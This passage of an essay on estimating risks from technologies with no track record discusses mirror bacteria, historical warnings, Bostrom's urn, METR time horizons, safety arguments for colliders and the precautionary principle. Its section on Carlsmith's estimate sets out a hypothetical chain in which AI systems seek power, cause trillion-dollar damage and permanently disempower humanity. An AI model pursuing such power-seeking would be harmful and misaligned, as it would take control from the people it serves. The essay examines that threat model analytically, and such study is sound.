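The signatories recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards. A laboratory could design the bacteria to depend on a chemical that does not exist in nature, but mutations or mistakes might let them survive without it, and someone else could remove the safeguard on purpose. The signatories wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because drugs made from them could last longer in the body. They thought whole mirror bacteria offered few benefits that scientists could not get in another way.

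Some of the scientists who signed the warning about mirror life had spent years working towards it, and most had at first doubted it posed a major risk. Their warning is more credible because they were arguing against work that could have advanced their own careers. By the time The Biologist published *Danger in the mirror*, the signatories believed nobody was still trying to make mirror bacteria.

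Institutions took up the warning unusually quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, which could lead to regulation. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, published in February 2026, describes catastrophic harm as plausible and reports that some scientists want research to stop short of making a mirror ribosome. According to BBC Science Focus, an advisory board to the United Nations concluded in March that the ability to make mirror life was growing, and noted that laboratories had already built enzymes that copy mirror DNA.

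The United States government's July policy went furthest. In a footnote, it bars federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. The ban does not apply to privately funded laboratories, and in most cases researchers may still design organisms on a computer.

This broad agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the institutions were reacting to one analysis by one group, and endorsing its predictions does not test them. The World Health Organization's account, for example, follows the *Science* article closely and repeats its estimate of at least a decade.

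Dockrill reports that the *Lancet* Commission left out mirror life because it does not exist yet. That rule is reasonable for a study that counts years of healthy life, but a reader could easily take the omission to mean the danger is small. AI was included partly because someone had already asked forecasters for a numerical estimate of its risk.

### What the accurate warnings had in common

Each of these warnings contained two claims, that someone could build the technology and that it would then cause the predicted harm. The evidence was often much stronger for one claim than for the other.

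| Warning | Could anyone build it? | Would it do the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction, 1934 | No suitable element known | Yes, if such an element existed |
| Chain reaction, spring 1939 | Probably, after the neutron measurements | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes, laboratories had begun | No direct evidence, and later tests were reassuring |
| Grey goo, 1986 | No known route | Perhaps, if it could feed itself outdoors |
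| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Not yet, but some parts exist | Tests on molecules suggest so; no test on a cell |

Only the 1939 warning about atomic bombs had good evidence both that the technology could be built and that it would be dangerous, and it was the one that came true. Several laboratories had measured nuclear fission, and physicists could describe how to use it in a bomb, even though the engineering would be very difficult. The warning about grey goo lacked a comparable account of how to build the self-replicating machines it described. Scientists did know how to make bacteria with recombinant DNA, but the warning that these bacteria could cause cancer lacked evidence that they would infect anyone.

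A rule that demanded a known process and a traceable route would have worked well in three of the cases. But it would have rejected Szilard's idea in 1934, when an early start on controlling the technology might have been most useful. Most of the details of his idea were wrong, but he could state exactly which discovery would make the danger real: a reaction that releases more neutrons than it absorbs. When fission was discovered, he needed only days to see what physicists had to measure next.

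A warning about an unfinished technology is much more useful if it identifies the missing step. The mirror life group did this by naming a complete mirror genome and a full set of mirror proteins as components that nobody should make. Drexler's missing step was the replicator itself, so there was little to watch in the meantime. The mirror life example also qualifies Yann LeCun's argument that nobody in 1925 could have made a jet airliner safe. Biologists cannot make a mirror bacterium safe today either, but they can say which experiments would bring one closer.

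Rutherford was less wrong than his reputation suggests. He said correctly that known methods would not work, and in 1936 he added that neutrons might open up new possibilities. The physicist Robert Millikan went much further, convinced that the creator had put "some foolproof elements into his handiwork" and that people were powerless to do damage on such a scale. The lack of a known method was good evidence that no one would build a bomb in 1934, but it did not support Millikan's conclusion that no one ever would.

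The claim that the technology can be built has better support for superintelligent AI than it had for grey goo. Developers keep producing more capable systems with methods they already know how to use, although nobody knows whether those methods lead to superintelligence. The claim that it would be dangerous is less developed, and Gary Marcus complains about this gap. That claim is also harder to test than it was for recombinant DNA, because experiments on mice can't show what a system more capable than people would do.

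### A small and selected sample

Four cases cannot show how often such warnings come true. Suppose the first three are settled and only the warning about the bomb was correct. Even if these three were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1% to 91%.

Writers return to the same cases of early warning because they are famous and because each centres on an articulate person who spoke up early. MIRI, for example, looked into Szilard because it was searching for early efforts to avert predicted problems. Warnings that sounded foolish and came to nothing have mostly been forgotten, so the remaining cases probably make early warnings look more accurate than they were.

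A list of past warnings also leaves out harm that nobody foresaw. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe gases for refrigerators because they didn't burn or poison people. In 1974, more than forty years later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would damage the ozone layer. No one had given an earlier warning that could be judged right or wrong.

Successful prevention is just as hard to count. If scientists and governments keep mirror bacteria from being made, the prediction that the bacteria would spread and kill will remain untested. People in 2060 could not tell from the historical record whether the 2024 warning had averted a disaster or had been a false alarm like grey goo.

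## How can a risk with no track record be estimated?

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history. He reasoned that human knowledge strongly influences events, and that no scientific method can predict how it will grow, because anyone who could predict a discovery would already have made it. His argument seems to rule out any estimate of the danger from an invention that does not exist yet.

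In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argued that nobody can list the possible outcomes for civilisation, let alone give them probabilities, because they depend on ideas people have not had yet, including ideas for preventing disasters. In Russian roulette, by contrast, anyone can calculate the odds, because nothing the player thinks can change the outcome. Deutsch called forecasts of civilisation's future prophecy. One that he criticised was the astronomer Martin Rees's 2003 estimate that civilisation had about even odds of getting through the century without a serious setback.

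If this argument is sound, reassuring forecasts fail too, because the claim that the chance of disaster is negligible is also a claim about future discoveries.

Popper accepted that a scientist could predict what would happen in a society under stated conditions. He objected only to predicting history as far as new knowledge would affect it. This leaves room for more modest judgements. In 1934, physicists could say that atoms held enough energy for a terrible weapon, that no law of physics ruled out releasing it, and that nobody knew how. Nobody could have predicted that uranium would be the element in Leo Szilard's chain reaction, or that Otto Hahn would discover fission four years later.

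Deutsch holds that people can achieve anything the laws of nature permit if they have the right knowledge. Those laws permit a physical object with human intelligence, since the brain is one and runs on about 20 watts. No known law limits intelligence to the human level. Superintelligence is therefore probably possible, but we can't infer from this when anyone will build it or what it would do.

Deutsch's objection is strongest against precise figures for a whole century. It is weaker for forecasts over a few years, when most of the relevant methods already exist, and people have to make decisions either way. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it, without large statistical trials to draw on. Price argues that rough, contested probabilities are unavoidable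 when doing nothing is one of the options.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many white and grey balls but no black one. Bostrom thinks this is mostly luck, because nobody has been checking in advance how dangerous a technology would be.

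He illustrated a black ball by imagining that nuclear weapons were easy to make from materials as ordinary as metal and glass. Among billions of people, a few would want to use them, and no police force could stop them all. His hypothesis is that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become much better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. He defined devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

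The urn is a good way to see how little the record of survival proves. Suppose people have drawn 1,000 important inventions, all of them safe. If three balls in every 1,000 were black and each draw were independent, the chance of this record would be

0.997^1000 ≈ 5%.

That is unlikely but possible, and the chance of drawing a black ball in the next 1,000 would then be 95%. An urn with only one black ball in a million could produce the same safe record, but the chance of drawing a black ball in the next 1,000 would be about 0.1%.

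Critics of the urn model object that the draws are neither random nor independent. Researchers usually have some idea of what they might discover, as did the biologists who called for a halt to work on mirror bacteria. Bostrom allowed for this by suggesting that the balls might differ in texture, which would give a clue to their colour. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) criticises the study of existential risk more broadly for seeming committed to technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own path whatever people decide. The urn model encourages this belief because it assumes that people will keep drawing balls.

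Inventions also change how dangerous other inventions are. A cheap way of making viruses would be much less dangerous in a world that already had vaccines against them. Bostrom accepted this too, and wrote of periods of vulnerability that open with one discovery and close with another. Some critics argue that faster progress could therefore be safer. Suppose the urn still holds ten inventions, including a dangerous one and the protection against it. If people draw one at a time, the dangerous invention comes out before the protection half the time. If they draw two at a time, the pair comes out together in one case out of nine, so the dangerous invention comes out first only 44% of the time.

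This assumes that a protection works as soon as someone invents it. Scientists at Moderna designed their COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic code in January 2020, but the vaccine had to go through trials, and the public didn't get the first doses until December. A dangerous invention may not need trials. Faster progress helps only if people can put protections to use about as quickly as someone can misuse a dangerous invention.

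The urn analogy is a useful warning against relying on past survival, but it can't provide a probability because nobody knows how many black balls the urn holds, if any.

### Multiplying the steps of an argument

One way to get a number is to break a catastrophe into steps, estimate how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) for the danger that AI systems with the wrong goals might take power from people by 2070.

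| Step | Probability if the earlier steps happen | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but are still attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
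| 4. Some of these systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. Carlsmith published it in 2021 and had raised his estimate to more than 10% by May 2022. His figures are judgements, like those of the forecasters in the 2022 tournament, but a reader can see how each one affects the result. For example, someone who thinks people would regain control after a disaster can lower step 5 from 40% to 10%, which reduces the total to 1.3%.

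The table makes it easier to see where people disagree but does not settle the disagreement. Other researchers who reviewed the argument and estimated the same steps themselves reached totals from far below 1% to more than 75%.

A common objection to estimating a risk by multiplying the probabilities of many steps is that the result comes out too low. Few people like to give a probability close to 100%, and a forecaster who never goes above 80% can't get a total above about 26% from six steps, however strong the evidence. Splitting the same argument into twelve steps would lower that limit to about 7%.

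Forecasters also forget that the probability of each step has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles that experts expected to stop him is probably stronger than they thought, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%. Similarly, an AI system that had already done a trillion dollars of damage despite people's efforts to stop it would probably be hard to stop from doing more.

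Dividing an outcome into steps can also bias the estimate of risk upward. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued in 2022 that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If it needed five, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival would be only 33% and the chance of disaster 67%. This arithmetic is as sound as Carlsmith's. An analyst who divides only one outcome into steps tends to make that outcome look unlikely, so it helps to try the calculation both ways and ask why the answers differ.

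Carlsmith's total also covers only one route to catastrophe. It leaves out the risk that people use AI to make biological weapons, and the slow collapse that Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes. Even if every number in the table were right, the total risk from AI would be higher than 5%.

Researchers can look for evidence on each step separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) examined claims closely related to Carlsmith's premises and found the evidence concerning but inconclusive. The first step, which depends on how capable AI systems become, has changed fastest since then.

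### Extending a trend

The best-known measure of that progress is the time horizon from METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experts to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the AI system try each task six times and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

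An AI system with a 27-hour horizon would usually work for far less than 27 hours on a task of that length, because AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Its chance of success would also vary from task to task, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

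In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the horizons of public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the horizon after t months would be

27 × 2^(t / 3.6) hours.

The horizon would double 3.3 times in a year, growing about tenfold to roughly 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. After two years it would be about 2,700 hours, well over a year of one person's work.

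The two-year forecast changes by a factor of nine depending on which past period is used to estimate the doubling time. METR had found a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, the horizon would reach only 89 hours after one year and 290 after two.

Errors in the horizons themselves matter less. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current rate of growth, horizons 2.3 times too long would delay any later milestone by only about four months. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

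Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI can complete may not be equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people about 30 minutes were hardly any more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI has a scale on which equal steps always mean equal gains in ability. Researchers can say with some confidence which model is better, but have much more trouble measuring the difference.

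Forecasts based on the trend have had a mixed record even over one year. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, extended the trend to predict a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that she had been much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. METR's November estimate was 27 hours, close to her first forecast. The tasks had changed in between, so this doesn't prove that her revision was wrong, but it suggests that one new result can lead a forecaster to revise too far.

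In a January note, one of the measure's main designers called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught" (METR, 2026). Projects of that length usually involve other people, while METR's tasks are self-contained. He also pointed out that horizons differ between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee was only about two minutes.

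Office work shows a similar gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tasks that METR added to test judgement. AI systems designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

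Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. His reconstruction of the trend put the length of task that models could complete 80% of the time at 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. Part of that gap may come from his method, because he inferred the task lengths from a separate index of test scores. Some of the tasks that employees gave the models may also have been impossible. Even so, a gap this large suggests that 270 hours on METR's tasks would correspond to much less in ordinary research.

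### Why task length does not measure danger

Even a perfect forecast of time horizons would not show how much harm AI will do. Writing an accounting program might take a person 270 hours and endanger nobody, while an officer can launch a missile in minutes. Time horizons also don't measure whether an AI system would try to do damage, whether it has access to anything dangerous, or whether safeguards would stop it. No one knows of a horizon at which catastrophe becomes likely. Similarly, the number of nuclear warheads helps to show how destructive a war could be but not how likely one is.

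The trend is evidence for the first step in Carlsmith's chain. If recent progress justified raising that step from 65% to 95%, the total would rise from 5.1% to 7.5%. If the first two steps were both certain, it would be 9.9%. The remaining steps depend on what such systems would do and whether people could stop them, and a graph of task length provides little evidence about either.

Extrapolating a trend also requires a reason to expect its causes to continue. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown, but a curve that will later level off can look exponential at first. Progress could slow if chips, electricity or money run short, or speed up if AI takes over more of its own development.

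### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Someone who calculates a very small risk may have made a mistake. Toby Ord and two colleagues at Oxford worked out how to allow for that. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument about its risk is sound. If the catastrophe happens, either the argument was sound or it was not, so

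P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. P(X|A) stands for the probability of X given A, so the formula becomes

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the risk if its own argument is right. Suppose that risk is one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. Then

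P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001.

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so lowering the report's figure would hardly change the total.

One chance in a thousand is probably too small an allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the best journals. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, though many were only rounding or copying mistakes. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them.

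An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. The true age is about 4.5 billion years. His theory was incomplete because he did not know about radioactivity. The American designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb had a good theory but an incomplete model. They ignored a reaction of one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because of a calculation error, in which two pieces of software used different units.

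If an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, allowing for error in the argument raises the estimate, because almost any other figure would be higher. By the same reasoning, allowing for error would lower an estimate of 99.9%. Critics of the formula might reply that extra uncertainty could just as well lower an estimate as raise it, but that is true only of middling estimates.

Another worry is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, and that holding on to it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two tiny risks cancel out. The reply is persuasive in this case, but it depends on judging which mechanisms are plausible, so the formula alone isn't enough to decide which fears deserve attention.

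### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley on how an atomic bomb might work, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the bomb's heat could set off nuclear reactions in the air. If nitrogen nuclei fused and released enough energy to make their neighbours fuse, the reaction might spread around the world. Hans Bethe, another physicist at the meeting, soon calculated that it would die out.

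In a later report, completed in 1946, Teller and two Los Alamos colleagues compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen fused very easily, and still found that the losses were larger at every temperature. At the temperature where the two were closest, the losses were only about 1.6 times the energy released, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air that far. They still called further work "highly desirable", because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

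Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe rejected the story and said the reaction was impossible. Even if he was right about the physics, the formula would still apply to anyone who had to decide before the first test in July 1945.

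Suppose such a person gave the calculation one chance in a thousand of containing a serious flaw. If the chance of ignition given a flaw was one in a thousand, the total risk would be one in a million, below Compton's limit. If it was one in a hundred, the total would be ten in a million, above the limit. The decision would therefore depend on the chance of ignition given a flaw, which no calculation about nitrogen could supply. Skilled people can leave out a reaction even in extremely serious work, as happened in another Los Alamos fusion calculation, for Castle Bravo.

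Bethe's argument had an advantage over a prediction of the bomb's power because it only had to show which of two quantities was larger. In that kind of argument, exaggerating the danger makes a finding of safety more reliable. Choosing a worst case for AI is much harder because no agreed equation relates a system's abilities to the harm it would do.

### Particle colliders and black holes

Physicists have faced similar questions about particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, some people feared that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Cosmic rays have been causing violent collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. A study used this fact to put the risk at less than two in a billion per year of operation.

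The study needed about 30 steps. If each had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be

1 − 0.9999^30 ≈ 0.3%.

That is more than a million times the stated risk. The safety case also had a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Even if collisions sometimes destroyed planets, anyone alive to ask about the risk would be on a planet that had survived. The Earth's survival alone is therefore weak evidence that such collisions are safe.

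Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by considering when the Earth formed. If catastrophes often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe could reach them. The Earth formed fairly late, so catastrophes must be rare. They concluded that the risk from colliders was less than one in a trillion a year. Correcting the flaw therefore gave a smaller maximum risk than the original study had. A faulty argument can still have a true conclusion, which is a reason not to make P(X|not A) very large.

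Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability for this, but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, put it at less than 10^−40 at a conference in Oxford. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance that his reasoning was wrong would be 10^28 times larger than the risk he gave.

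The published safety case was stronger than his number because it relied on three arguments. Mangano and the physicist Steven Giddings first argued that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not evaporate, it should keep its electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth and did no harm. If that was wrong too, black holes that could consume the Earth quickly would also have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail for the world to be in danger. Ord and colleagues praise this approach because each independent argument reduces the risk left by the earlier ones.

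They still thought in 2008 that the case needed more work. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and 6.5 billion people were at risk, the probability of disaster had to be below

1,000 / 6,500,000,000 ≈ 0.00000015.

"Probing the Improbable" examined the argument that the Large Hadron Collider was safe. If that argument had one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% for the risk to be acceptable, and the paper found no good reason to assume it was that low. A physicist could fairly answer that a flaw in the argument would not create a dangerous black hole, and that 0.15% is already high for an event that requires several well-supported theories to be wrong together. The collider began high-energy collisions in 2010 and has done no such harm. But survivors would observe this whether the risk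 had been one in a thousand or zero, so it can't settle who was right about the odds.

### Applying the correction to AI

Most estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are far larger than one in a billion, so correcting for the chance that the argument behind them is unsound matters much less. Suppose the argument for Carlsmith's 5.1% has a 10% chance of being unsound, and that the risk would be 1% if it were. The combined estimate is 4.7%, almost the same as the original.

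It matters a great deal to someone who thinks the danger is tiny. The lowest estimate in the collection discussed earlier was 0.0005%. Give the reasoning behind it a 5% chance of being wrong, and suppose that the AI experts' figure of 3% applies if it is. The total becomes

(0.0005% × 0.95) + (3% × 0.05) ≈ 0.15%,

or about 300 times the original. This does not show that the true risk is 0.15%. Almost all of the result comes from the 3%, which is itself a guess, and someone who replaced it with 0.01% would get about 0.001%. The calculation does show that anyone who wants to defend a very low figure has to be extremely confident in the argument for it. Arguments about how companies, governments and unfamiliar machines will behave have no cosmic rays to check them against, so that confidence is harder to justify than it was for the colliders.

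Ord and colleagues recommend several ways to make a risk estimate more reliable. Analysts can test the same reasoning on smaller, more common accidents, have others repeat the calculation, and look for independent arguments that lead to the same answer. They can also appoint a "red" team to argue that the danger is real while a "blue" team tries to make a neutral assessment. METR's review of Anthropic's case on loss of control was a partial version of this, but its reassurance rested mainly on one argument, that the models' abilities were limited, whereas the physicists had three.

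## Does "we cannot rule it out" justify precaution?

Nobody can prove that future AI will not cause a catastrophe. Some people think this alone is a reason to hold back its development. They usually appeal to the precautionary principle, the rule that uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay preventing it. Lawyers and environmentalists developed the principle to deal with pollution. Its weak and strong forms would require very different things of an AI developer.

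### Two forms of the principle

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) says that states facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment. The UN climate convention of the same year uses almost the same words, but goes slightly further by saying that governments should take precautionary measures, at the lowest possible cost.

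This weak form only rules out using scientific uncertainty as a reason not to act. The philosophers Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, report the objection that someone who takes no precautions, but never mentions scientific uncertainty, has complied with it perfectly. The American legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the weak form a truism, though a useful one against people who demand proof of harm. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we were sure it was a problem. For AI, the weak form answers the complaint that the danger is unproven, but gives no guidance on what to do about it.

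The strong form of the precautionary principle comes from a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and officials at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, published in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if the harm would be neither serious nor irreversible. It also puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public", so an AI developer would have to show that its next model was safe.

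The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that defenders of the strong form usually want evidence of safety up to an agreed threshold, not proof beyond all doubt. They also have a good practical argument. If a company may carry on until somebody proves harm, it has a reason not to look for dangers, and requiring it to show that its product is safe gives it a reason to look. But the threshold is hard to set for AI. Drug companies can run trials on thousands of patients, whereas nobody has a comparable trial for whether people would keep control of a system more capable than they are.

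### "Big bang, low bar"

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a short defence of taking AI risk seriously, Huw Price argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was replying to the *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price argued that the editors could not have known extinction was unlikely enough to dismiss, though he did not argue that it was likely.

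Price's case depends on the difference in harm between dismissing a real danger (a false negative) and guarding against one that is not real (a false positive). Emergency doctors test many patients who are not having a heart attack, because missing one could be fatal. Criminal courts accept the opposite error and acquit some guilty people, because convicting an innocent person is worse. If AI could kill everyone, a false negative would be about the worst mistake possible. He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to dismiss the concern.

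His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. On the day before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets' rubber seals, argued for hours that the seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had said it aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that NASA's engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

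The later record supports the engineers. NASA flew shuttles 135 times and lost two. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing at least one shuttle would have been about 0.13%, compared with 74% at a risk of 1 in 100.

However, the *Challenger* engineers knew which part might fail and why. AI researchers are not in that position, and Price accepts that their connection to the feared technology is less direct. The *Challenger* evidence was also good, and waiting for warmer weather would have done NASA little harm, so almost any decision rule would have recommended the delay.

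Price also suggests the airline accident rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one in 10 million flights. The superforecasters' estimate of about 0.4% by 2100, which the *Lancet* Commission used, is 40,000 times higher. Even the lowest estimate in the collection discussed earlier, 0.0005%, is 50 times higher, so by Price's standard even the most sceptical of those forecasters ought to take the danger seriously.

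The comparison is loose, since airlines take their small risk more than once a second, while the AI estimates cover most of a century. It also can't serve as a test for whether to allow a technology. The formula of Ord and colleagues shows that a safety argument with a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw can rarely establish a risk below one in 10 million. A government that required such a low figure before allowing any powerful new technology might never allow one.

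Price's reasoning works much better as a standard for what deserves attention. It supports research almost as well, because research costs little compared with the possible loss and might show that the danger is smaller or larger than people think. It doesn't justify restricting AI without further argument, because a low bar for worries about AI must also apply to worries about the effects of restricting it. Price himself recommended a research community that included people concerned with both short-term and long-term risks, not a ban.

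### What is a 0.4% chance worth?

A calculation shows what more an argument for restriction needs. Let p be the chance that AI kills everyone, and take the world's population as 8 billion. If p is 0.4%, the expected number of deaths is

0.004 × 8,000,000,000 = 32 million.

A measure that cut the chance by a tenth, from 0.4% to 0.36%, would save

0.0004 × 8,000,000,000 = 3.2 million lives in expectation.

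Suppose the measure works by delaying AI that would have prevented 1% of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. Each year of delay would then lead to 600,000 more deaths, and after a little over five years these deaths would equal the number of lives the measure saved.

| Chance of extinction (p) | Expected deaths | Lives saved by cutting p by a tenth | Delay that would cost as many lives |
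|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005% (lowest estimate) | 40,000 | 4,000 | 2.4 days |
| 0.4% (superforecasters) | 32 million | 3.2 million | 5.3 years |
| 3% (AI experts) | 240 million | 24 million | 40 years |

The 1% is invented, and changing it would change the last column in proportion. But the range from days to decades comes entirely from p, and forecasters' estimates of p differ by this much.

The result depends just as much on whether the measure works. If it had a one in ten chance of cutting the risk, and otherwise did nothing, it would save an expected 320,000 lives at the superforecasters' figure, and the acceptable delay would fall to about six months. Some measures might also backfire, for example by driving careful developers out of the field and leaving careless ones. If a measure had a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth, the expected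 saving would be 640,000 lives. If the chances were equal, it would be zero, however large p was. A high estimate of the danger makes a good measure more valuable and a bad one more harmful, but it isn't evidence of whether a particular measure is good or bad.

Research passes this test more easily than delay does. Even at the lowest estimate of p, cutting the risk by a tenth would be worth as much as preventing 4,000 deaths, or $52 billion at the $13 million per death that American regulators use. A research programme with a 1% chance of achieving this would be worth about $520 million. The $13 million is what a rich country would pay, so a worldwide figure would be lower, but the case for some research does not depend on believing the more alarming forecasts.

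The case for precaution would usually be stronger if we counted people not yet born, or if we treated a small chance that everyone dies as worse than 32 million certain deaths.

### A mathematician who had worried about climate change

In his October 2026 post, Gowers describes how he came to take extinction by AI more seriously. Until recently his "anxiety of choice" had been climate change, which had led him to eat much less meat. He knew that many intelligent people worried more about AI, and that he had thought about it much less.

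That summer, another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was leaving research to work on AI safety. He then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and invited Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers was not an expert and was less worried than Tsimerman, but he accepted because he did not know how worried he ought to be and thought the stakes were high enough that as many people as possible should think about the problem.

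Price's argument can reasonably give people a reason to study the question. Doubt about a huge possible loss led Gowers to do so, but he did not treat the doubt as evidence that the loss was likely. He admits that he had avoided the subject, partly because he feared what he would owe his young grandson if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years. He also came to think that better-informed people had long ago answered his old objections, such as that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. Learning that an objection has been answered is a good reason to read further, though the answer may also be wrong.

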